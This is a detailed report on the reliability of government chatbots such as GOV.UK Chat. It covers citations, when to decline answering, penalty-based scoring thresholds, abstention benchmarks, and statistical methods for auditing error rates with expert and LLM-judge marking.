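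No government chatbot seems to have a published click rate for its source links. The Government Digital Service analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot of GOV.UK Chat but hasn't said how many people opened a source. Its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes users following the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. The team also found that some users believed the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and that others expected to spot any mistakes themselves. After the team improved its warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate.

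That leaves about one in five who didn't understand this, yet the government relies on users to check. Under "human review", GDS's transparency record describes users checking the linked pages themselves. Canadians in a 2025 study summarised by Digital Government Hub (2025) said they wanted clear citations on government AI content, but people can want citations without intending to open them.

Citations can also make people too confident if they don't check them. Sohn et al. (2025) cite research in which the presence of a citation raised trust, even when the source was irrelevant. People who opened a source and found that it didn't match the answer trusted the answer much less. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem) cites evidence that opening sources can help people judge how far to rely on an answer, although few people open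 them.

A reasonable defence of citations is that they help the journalists, auditors and advisers who do check. Without a link, a reporter has to search for the record, which was slow even for the annotators in the Treasury Bulletin test. One person's check can also help many others if it leads an agency to correct a mistake.

Chatbot answers are harder to check on other people's behalf than published pages. A mistake on a guidance page is visible to everyone who opens it, so one careful reader can report it for all of them. A chatbot may give a journalist a correct answer and a resident a wrong one, because small changes in a question's wording can alter the reply, as they did in New York. An auditor can check the resident's answer only if the agency has kept it.

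Some people never open a link, so the agency has to check the answer before they see it. Looking up the contract number and matching the figure takes so little computing that the agency can do both every time. A judge model could check the remaining claims, but users would wait longer. The Government Digital Service is considering showing the first part of each answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but they would start reading before any program could check the whole answer.

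## When should the system decline to answer?

If an answer fails one of these checks, the system still has to reply to the resident, and the best reply depends on why it has no good answer. The chatbot in the table covers only the council's contracts and payments.

| Situation | Question | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The question is out of scope | "Which day do you collect my bins?" | "I can only answer questions about the council's contracts and payments. The recycling page lists collection days." |
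| The record does not exist | "Who won contract C-950?" | "The council has not issued a contract with that number. Its register lists every contract and ends at C-412." |
| The record exists but the search missed it | "What has the council paid Harlow Cleaning?" | "I found no payments to 'Harlow Cleaning' in the data published since April 2026. The council may use another name for the company, and it doesn't have to publish payments of £30,000 or less." |
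| The question is ambiguous | "What did the council spend on this contract?" | "Do you want the amount paid so far, or the total value of the contract?" |
| The sources conflict | "How much had the council paid on C-104 by the end of March?" | "The payments table shows £0.9m and the annual accounts show £0.8m. I can't tell which is right, but the finance team can explain the difference." |

If a question could refer to either of two figures, the chatbot could give both instead of asking which one the resident meant. Asking makes more sense when a resident mentions "the cleaning contract" and the council has fourteen of them.

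Two different figures don't always conflict. If the council revised the first one, the chatbot should give the revised figure. If neither replaces the other, giving the resident both is more useful than refusing to answer.

### "I found no record" doesn't mean "there is no record"

An empty search result doesn't prove that a record doesn't exist, as the gaps in USAspending showed. To establish that it doesn't, the system needs a complete list to check, such as a register of every contract number.

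Suppose residents ask about 100 contracts they have read about in the local paper, the database includes 80 of them, and the search finds 90% of those. The search then finds 72 contracts, misses 8, and correctly returns nothing for the other 20. If the chatbot replies "There is no record" to all 28 empty searches, it is wrong 8 times (29%), whereas "I found no record" would be true every time.

The difference matters to a resident deciding whether to complain about a contract. A useful reply also lists the dates and names that the system searched for, so the resident can try others.

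Searching again before declining can help. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that lists what is missing from the first results and runs a new search for it. In the paper's example, a system without this step is asked which of two television finales ran longer and might report that it "found no explicit runtimes", although a second search would find them. The product answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly, even when it had to choose between four document collections. Google sells the product, and the score doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

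### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose and improve their models, so they favour models that guess. Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than declining when the search fails.

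*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on 4,326 questions about obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

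The researchers' remedy is to charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At t = 0.9, it costs 9. A model that is 80% confident would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and should decline. At 95% confidence it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and should answer. (At t = 0.75 the cost is 3, although the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.)

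Stating the scoring rule in the model's instructions helps, but not enough. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how each question would be scored, and the models generally declined more often as the threshold for answering rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Who should set the threshold?

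The system should decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, t, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer about an appeal saves someone a 20-minute phone call, and a wrong one causes three hours of extra work. The harm is nine times the benefit, so t should be 0.9. If a wrong answer about library opening hours wastes only as much time as a right one saves, t can be 0.5. If a mistake about a deadline costs a family a month's benefit payment, t should probably be above 0.99.

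A model's developer can't judge for every user how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules for its models say only that a right answer is best, no answer is second best and a wrong answer is worst. In the earlier version of their paper, they call it impractical to base penalties for wrong answers on real harms, because those harms vary with the question, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general benchmark, but a tax authority knows what its chatbot is for and can find out how much harm its mistakes do.

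The agency should therefore set t, with a separate value for each kind of question. But it shouldn't do so alone, because the agency saves money when the chatbot replaces a phone call, while the citizen bears the consequences of most mistakes. An agency under pressure to cut its call centre could be tempted to choose a low threshold. Publishing the values would let advice charities and auditors challenge them.

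### What happens when the evidence is partial?

Supplying documents makes models less likely to decline, even when the documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context*, a 2024 study by Joren, Zhang and colleagues with Google, calls the supplied text "sufficient" if it contains enough to give a definite answer. Text on the right subject can still be insufficient. For example, an award notice for C-104 can't show what the council has paid.

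In one comparison, models declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents lacked the information needed.

The effect was especially large for Gemma, a smaller Google model. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The two figures may not cover the same questions, because the ones left with insufficient text were probably harder. Even so, a gap of 56 points is a strong reason not to give a model loosely related pages and rely on it to detect what is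 missing.

Models also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, had an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question, or used the text to fill one gap in what they had learned. These answers count as successes on a benchmark, but they are less useful in a public service because the supplied record does not support them.

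All these models are now old, and the questions covered general knowledge, often requiring several facts from different documents, so the figures shouldn't be read as error rates for a current government chatbot.

### Have newer models learned to decline?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, and others left out essential information. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. Someone who asks whether they need to file a tax return, but doesn't mention their income, leaves out the same kind of detail.

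Larger models were hardly any better than small ones at declining questions that lacked a necessary detail. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Two of them declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out. A carefully written instruction to decline such questions helped both kinds of model.

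Several results from 2026 point the same way:

- Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were again worse at declining than the ordinary ones, and worse than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed.
- *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models aren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline and explain what was missing matched or beat much larger ones.
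- *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) covers questions that involve images, which matters for scanned accounts. Three leading models answered nearly all the unanswerable questions under ordinary instructions. A very strongly worded instruction to decline raised the score on such questions from 1% to 41%.

Models are better at declining when they simply haven't learned a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and its other published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

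Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If wrong answers lose no points, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 68 points to 59 per 100 questions. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 45 = 14 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 198 = −130. However, the test doesn't deduct 9 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 might decline more often if its instructions stated that penalty.

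These results show that leading models can decline to answer. They don't show that the models notice when a question is missing a detail, which is a different skill and probably more important for public guidance.

### Three ways to decide

The simplest method is for the system to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decline if the estimate falls below a threshold. It can ask the model for a probability, or answer the question twice and decline if the answers differ. When Kalai and colleagues tried the second approach with GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. For almost any public service, avoiding about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions is worth losing 7 right ones.

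Answering twice costs at least twice as much, and it catches a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it. A model that adds the £1.2m award to the £1.5m amendment will probably do so both times, and the system will accept £2.7m because the two answers match.

In a second method, another model reads the question and the retrieved passages before the system answers, and decides whether the passages contain an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this decision in a study by Joren and colleagues and agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 examples. Similarly, Zurich's open data system stops when no dataset fits the question.

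This check depends on a good search, since it can't distinguish a record that doesn't exist from one the search missed. It also doesn't test whether the text is true. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a passage as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong, so a superseded award notice would pass as evidence of the contract's value. The system still needs a separate check that the record hasn't been superseded.

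The third method uses marked answers to choose the cut-off. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right. Models' own estimates are often not calibrated, so developers use questions with known answers to measure how often answers with each score are right. Joren and colleagues used marked answers to combine confidence with the evidence check. At some answer rates, accuracy on the answered questions was 5 to 10 points higher than with confidence alone, but for Gemma on one set of questions the evidence check added nothing.

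To calibrate the system, an agency has to mark its answers to questions like the ones people really ask. If the agency marks 200 answers and finds 90% of them accurate, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. It has to repeat the work when it changes the model or the documents, because the old scores may no longer mean the same thing.

Developers can also train a model to decline. Tsvilodub and colleagues improved small reasoning models' performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average by rewarding them for stopping once they had identified the missing information. But in Joren and colleagues' experiments, models trained to decline still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Tests also have to include answerable questions, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out, or a model could score well by declining everything.

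### GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate

GOV.UK Chat is designed to decline questions outside government guidance. In the web pilot, it also failed to answer some questions on topics it did cover because it couldn't answer them with confidence as worded. The Government Digital Service responded by having it ask a clarifying question when a user's question is ambiguous. By March 2026 it was answering 88% of in-scope questions. The team doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement isn't clear. The team also doesn't say how it counts people who leave without replying to a clarifying question.

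The answer rate becomes more informative alongside the 90% accuracy figure. Assume that accuracy was measured only on questions the chatbot answered. Then, of 100 in-scope questions:

- 88 × 0.90 = about 79 get a fully accurate answer
- 88 × 0.10 = about 9 get a deficient answer
- 12 get no answer

About one in five people who ask a question the chatbot should cover don't get a fully accurate answer, usually because it doesn't answer at all.

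At t = 0.9, these results would score zero (79.2 − 9 × 8.8), the same as a chatbot that never answered. That score is too harsh, because many of the deficient answers are right but incomplete, and an incomplete answer rarely does nine times as much harm as a good answer does good. Still, the calculation shows why 90% accuracy might be fine for passport queries but not for benefit deadlines.

Answering the remaining 12 questions would also be risky, since they are probably the harder ones. If the chatbot got half of them right, 6 more people would get a good answer, but deficient answers would rise from 9 to 15.

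### The cost of refusing too much

The scoring rule gives a refusal zero points and ignores what the person does next. They may phone the agency, give up on a benefit or ask another chatbot. The other chatbot will almost certainly answer, since none of the 11 models in the CitizenQuery-UK test declined more than 1.4% of questions. Its answer may well be worse if the Government Digital Service is right that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than consumer assistants.

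An agency can include this in the threshold. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer and R the average value of what happens after a refusal. The chatbot should answer when:

p > (L + R)/(1 + L)

Suppose L is 9 and half the people who get a refusal turn to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. That chatbot's answers are worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. If the other half give up, an outcome worth 0, then R is −0.5 and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85. If refusals instead lead people to help worth 0.5 on average, the threshold rises to 0.95. A service with a good fallback can therefore be more cautious.

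Refusing often doesn't make the remaining answers reliable, either, as Ask Practical Law AI's results in the Stanford test showed.

One good fallback is to show the record itself. Instead of declining to say what the council "spent", the chatbot could display the award, the amendment and the payments for C-104, with their dates and labels. It should put them in the reply, because few people follow links. The model then doesn't have to add up or paraphrase any figures, although the search could still retrieve the wrong entries.

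This works well for a few rows of a table but less well for section 75 of the Procurement Act, because someone who couldn't follow the exceptions before asking probably won't follow them in the reply. A person may be the better fallback for such questions. Some GOV.UK Chat users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, and the team is working on a way to transfer users to a department's support staff within the same conversation.

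## How can an agency or an outsider measure the error rate?

An agency needs to know how often its chatbot is wrong, and about what, before it can set a sensible threshold for declining questions. The best test questions come from the chatbot's own log, because residents leave out dates, misspell suppliers' names and use vague words like "spent", while staff who make up questions tend to write clear, complete ones.

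### Drawing the questions

Suppose the council's chatbot received 10,000 questions last quarter, and 500 of them were about deadlines for bidding or for challenging an award. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 of those, too few to measure the rate of errors that could make a supplier lose a contract. The auditors can instead group the questions by type of record and by the harm a wrong answer could do, then sample 200 from each group. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented).

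| Group | Questions in the log | Answers marked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract values and suppliers, low harm | 7,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Payments, medium harm | 2,500 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Deadlines, high harm | 500 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The sample contains 68 wrong answers out of 600, or 11.3%. That overstates the chatbot's error rate, because deadlines make up a third of the sample but only 5% of real questions. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives:

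0.70 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.3%

The council should publish the 20% as well as the 6.3%, since a supplier asking about a deadline needs the former.

The auditors should also sample questions that the chatbot declined, to see whether it could have answered them. They also need the earlier turns of each conversation, because a question like "What about the second one?" can't be understood without them. An outsider usually has no log and has to approximate one, as CitizenQuery-UK did by modelling the wording of its questions on forum posts.

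### Writing the answers first

Next, the auditors save a copy of the records on a chosen day and mark every answer against it. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes a Google AI overview that put the cost of setting up a charity at £13 online or £40 by post. According to Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT), incorporating a company has cost £100 online or £124 by post since 1 February 2026. A copy saved in January would have been out of date within weeks. The auditors also have to state their assumptions, because the question here was about a charity and the company fee applies only if the charity becomes a company.

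Experts should write the reference answers before they see the chatbot's, so that a plausible reply doesn't sway them. For "What did the council spend on C-104?", the reference answer might require £0.9m, the word "paid" and the date of the latest payment. It could allow £1.5m if the chatbot labels it as the contract's current value. For a question about section 75 of the Procurement Act, the reference answer would list the exceptions that the chatbot must include.

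Two experts then mark each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. They record misstatements, omissions and inventions in separate columns, and note whether the cited record supports the answer. One answer can have several faults, so the columns may add up to more than the number of faulty answers. Separate columns let readers see whether a 10% error rate consists mostly of false deadlines or of missing links to a form.

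### How many answers are enough?

If a share p of n randomly chosen answers is accurate, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The Government Digital Service reviewed 1,338 answers in its app pilot of GOV.UK Chat. If 90% of the answers in a sample that size were accurate, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 answers with the same accuracy, it would be about 6 points. An overall score can be quite precise even if the accuracy on benefits, measured on only 100 answers, could be anywhere between 84% and 96%.

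The formula assumes that the answers are independent. In the pilot, each person asked about four questions on average, and one person's questions are often about the same thing, so the real margin is probably somewhat wider than 1.6 points.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that a chatbot makes none. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 answers would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A chatbot that passed such a test could still get up to about 10,000 of every million questions wrong.

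The precision of an error-rate estimate depends on the number of answers checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, looks at AI tools used by Home Office caseworkers. It criticises the department for having experts check only 0.3% of AI-written interview summaries between April and July. That share would mean 30 checks and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if there were 10,000 summaries, but 3,000 checks and a margin of about one point if there were a million.

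More worryingly, the same investigation found higher error rates in these live checks than in the pilot, where 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. The tools aren't public chatbots, but a council could also see error rates rise after launch, so it needs to keep measuring them.

### Can a judge model do the marking?

Experts can mark a few hundred answers, while a judge model can mark all 10,000. The council tests the judge by having it and the experts mark the same sample. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because if 90% of answers are sound, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything would score 0.

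Some language models judge answers with human-level agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other, and 27 of the 54 models tested reached that level. Results on rules and law are weaker. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a university policy assistant, GPT-5.4 and human raters had a kappa of 0.40 on whether answers stuck to the supplied text and only 0.14 on whether they were correct, with GPT-5.4 marking more generously. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and the kappa on predicted outcomes was 0.45. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but it is moderate on the scale used in *Unjamming Deferrals*. Of the four qualities the experts rated, the judge's ratings followed theirs least closely on factual consistency, which matters most for this report.

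The agreement rate also depends on which expert opinion the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the judge marked 37.9% of all answers wrong and the humans only 28.0%. The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. An auditor of official records might agree with the judge on some of these, because an underspecified answer may omit a condition. The council has to decide what counts as an error before it can tell whether the judge was wrong.

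### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the chatbot's answers as wrong. Comparison with the experts shows that it catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. The true error rate is then:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are wrong. The judge flags 53 of those and 47 of the 933 correct ones, for a total of 100.

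*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and shows that the uncorrected figure can err in either direction. This judge overstates the error rate when fewer than 20% of answers are wrong and understates it when more are. If 40% were wrong, it would flag only 35% of all answers.

The correction has its own uncertainty, because the council must estimate the catch rate and the false alarm rate from a sample. If the experts mark 200 random answers, only about 13 will be wrong. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of roughly 4.4 points around 6.7%, even with 10,000 judged answers. The experts' 200 marks alone would give a margin of about 3.5 points, so with this few marked answers, using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

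Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same marks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. It starts from the experts' result and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually hard or easy sample:

estimate = experts' error rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all answers − judge's flag rate on the sample)

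Suppose the experts find errors in 8% of the 200 answers. The judge flags 11% of those answers but 10% of all 10,000, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 8% + 0.5 × (10% − 11%) = 7.5%. Statisticians choose λ to make the margin as small as possible, and a useless judge gets a λ of about zero. With the judge in this example, the margin falls to about 2.7 points, which is as good as having the experts mark around 320 answers.

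A judge may mark one chatbot's answers less accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores a judge by adding its accuracy on right answers to its accuracy on wrong ones and subtracting 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and the one above scores 0.75. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and 0.09 when marking another's. Using the same correction for both models there led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A council that switches its chatbot to a new model should therefore have experts check the judge again.

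Real errors may be too rare to test the judge well. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) tested judges on written arguments by planting errors in the texts. A council could likewise take 100 correct answers, change £0.9m to £1.5m in some, delete an exception from others, and count how many of these errors the judge catches. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the share caught is probably an upper limit on the share of real errors the judge would catch.

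### What does asking once miss?

Two chatbots can both be 90% accurate and need different repairs. One might always fail on the same 10% of questions, perhaps because of a missing document, while the other might get any given question wrong one time in ten. A tester who asks each question only once can't tell the two apart.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of failure on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

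Small differences between models grew when every try had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under this stricter rule. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The top models usually failed on just one of the four related questions, so a test with one wording would often have missed the problem.

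These figures aren't error rates for official records, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models met the stricter standard for 83% to 97% of the sets. Single-try accuracy matters more to a resident who asks once, while consistency matters more to the agency, which may answer the same question thousands of times.

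A council's repeat test might use 100 questions, each worded four ways, with each wording asked four times. The wordings should include lower-case names and reordered words, which changed the replies of New York's chatbot. Because the resulting 1,600 answers cover only 100 separate questions, the margin of error for overall accuracy could be close to 6 points, rather than the 1.5 points that 1,600 independent answers would give.

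### Changing the record

Repeating a question can't show whether the chatbot is using the record, because a model can repeat a remembered figure very consistently. To check, the council can alter a private copy of its records and ask the chatbot again using that copy.

| Change in the test copy | Question | Answer that follows the record |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on C-104 fall from £0.9m to £0.7m | "What has the council paid on C-104?" | £0.7m |
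| The amendment disappears | "What is C-104 worth now?" | £1.2m |
| All payments on C-104 disappear | "What has the council paid on C-104?" | "I found no payments." |
| Section 75's limit for services rises from 10% to 12% | "Does an 11% price rise on a services contract need a notice?" | No, if nothing else about the contract changes |

The last test is probably the hardest, because the model may have learned the real Act in training. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of wrong answers came from models that accepted a false premise, or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. The changes should be small enough to be believable, because the earlier experiments with false dates produced different results when the dates were far off.

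Outsiders can't edit the documents behind GOV.UK Chat, but they can test how it handles real changes. A tester could ask about a fee the day before it rises and again the day after. The publishing system sends each new or updated page to the search index, according to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record. Repeating the question every hour would show how long the new fee takes to reach users.

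### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent errors by a model are mistakes by the examiner. After removing the questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues had 251 sets left. They then dropped 115, almost half, because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Researchers had written these simple questions with care. Official records are harder, and the lawyers who compared unemployment laws missed 135 provisions that a research tool had found.

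A few errors in the answer key can distort the measured error rate of an accurate chatbot. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, it will fail nearly 8% of the questions, and more than a third of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong. Auditors should therefore check every failed answer against the record again. They should also recheck some of the answers that passed, because reviewing just the failures can only raise the score.

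Answer keys also go out of date, as the revised Treasury figures did, so each one needs an expiry date or a link to the page it depends on. The Open Data Institute plans to refresh CitizenQuery-UK regularly and has released its code and data so that others can run it. But developers may train new models on public questions, which would inflate later scores. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private, a compromise that a government could copy.

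### How does the Government Digital Service test GOV.UK Chat?

The Government Digital Service combines automated tests, expert marking and live monitoring. Its six criteria are:

- whether an answer sticks to the retrieved text
- whether it addresses the question, or correctly handles one that is out of scope
- whether its facts are accurate
- whether it is complete
- whether the system performs consistently
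- whether it avoids harm to the government's reputation

Another model call checks each answer for advice, tone and quality before it reaches a user. Live monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. Staff also read conversation logs to find failures that the scores don't show.

This is a serious system, and it covers most of the audit described above. Outsiders can see only part of it.

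| Published | Private or apparently unpublished |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (90%) and answer rate (88%) | Accuracy by topic or by harm |
| The six criteria | A score for each one, and separate rates for misstatements and omissions |
| The number of answers reviewed | How often experts agreed with each other or with the judge model |
| The evaluation software | The test questions and ideal answers |
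| Documentation for the main application | Some configuration files and the monitoring code |

The evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, has an open licence. It compares expected answers with actual ones for each part of the system and can use Amazon's Nova models as judges. GOV.UK Chat has used Anthropic's models, so a Nova judge wouldn't be evaluating its own answers. But an outsider would need a working copy of the chatbot to generate new answers, and installing *govuk-chat* requires access to a private repository, according to its documentation. The code for finding unintended responses, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, is also private.

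There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of this secret, since developers could train models on the test questions and people could use details of the safety checks to evade them. Neither argument applies to accuracy by topic, which the team could probably calculate from answers it has already marked.

In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that the government assesses the chatbot's effectiveness through "structured user testing and independent evaluation". In her reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she names no independent evaluator of the chatbot's accuracy and gives no figure for it. She mentions work with the AI Security Institute, but only on guarding against malicious or inappropriate use.

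### Who should run the audit?

The agency has the logs, can alter a test copy of its records and can repeat a test every week. But it also chooses what to count and what to publish, and has an interest in a good result. In New York, the technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but a check of its arithmetic did not support the claim.

Independent testers have no such interest, and they can compare the government's chatbot with others. Full Fact scores consumer chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It publishes its questions and benchmark answers, and plans further reports over the next year. A small test by LITRG suggested lower accuracy on tax, and groups like it know which questions people tend to get wrong. The consumer organisation Which? has also put its readers' common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat. But none of these groups knows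 how often the public asks each question, so they can't calculate the service's error rate from their results.

A public auditor can obtain the agency's records and recalculate the figures, as New York's Comptroller did, but this is slow. The chatbot had been running for almost two years by the month that the Comptroller's audit examined.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the agency to mark answers routinely and release a sample of questions, answers and marks for outsiders to recheck. An auditor could examine the full set every year or two. Publishing a sample would have exposed a marking problem in New York much sooner, though finding the wrong denominator would still have required the logs.

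### Do governments have to test their chatbots?

Britain has detailed guidance on testing and a separate duty to disclose, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for public chatbots. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduced a framework with 11 principles that departments can adapt. Under the framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams should test in realistic conditions, match the rigour of testing to the possible harm, and keep monitoring after launch. High-risk systems may need an external audit before deployment. But the framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and it leaves each team to set its own maximum error rate.

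The duty to disclose comes from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a description of their tools. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) covers the standard's extension across central government. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is only recommended for the wider public sector. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a local authority's website as an example of a tool that could fall within its criteria. Our invented council's chatbot would match that example, but the council would not have to publish a record.

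Even in central government, a required record may be missing. Open Rights Group found no record for the two asylum tools and no plans to audit them independently. A record can also meet the standard without giving an error rate. GOV.UK Chat's record describes the testing methods and includes the claim that the system beats "industry standards", but gives no accuracy figure.

### After an update

The framework tells teams to retest whenever the model, the data or the software around them changes, and to use version control so they can reproduce problems. A model can change even if the agency does nothing. During Kelly and colleagues' project, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record lists a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, which is good practice because an auditor can then tell which model produced an answer.

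Retesting works best with the same questions. If the council put 200 questions to the old version and a different 200 to the new one, their error rates could differ by about 6 percentage points by chance, even if the two versions were equally good. If it reuses the same 200, it can look at only the answers whose marks changed. Suppose 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the update probably made the chatbot less accurate.

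### Telling people who got a wrong answer

Correcting the chatbot doesn't help someone who has already acted on its mistake. The agency needs to find the answers that relied on the faulty passage, ask those questions again, and contact the people whose answers have changed in a way that matters. To do this, it must have logged each question and answer with the date, the model version and the passages supplied.

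The Government Digital Service (GDS) appears to have much of what it would need. It stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses. According to its privacy notice for the pilot, GDS groups each person's conversations using a code linked to their sign-in. It keeps the conversations for 12 months, even if the user clears the history on their phone, and uses analytics to find problems that its own testing missed. It could probably add a correction to the affected person's conversation history.

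It doesn't seem to have published a procedure for doing so. The only statement under "appeals and review" in the transparency record is that the tool makes no decisions. The privacy notice gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal data, but that right probably doesn't cover a wrong answer about a general deadline.

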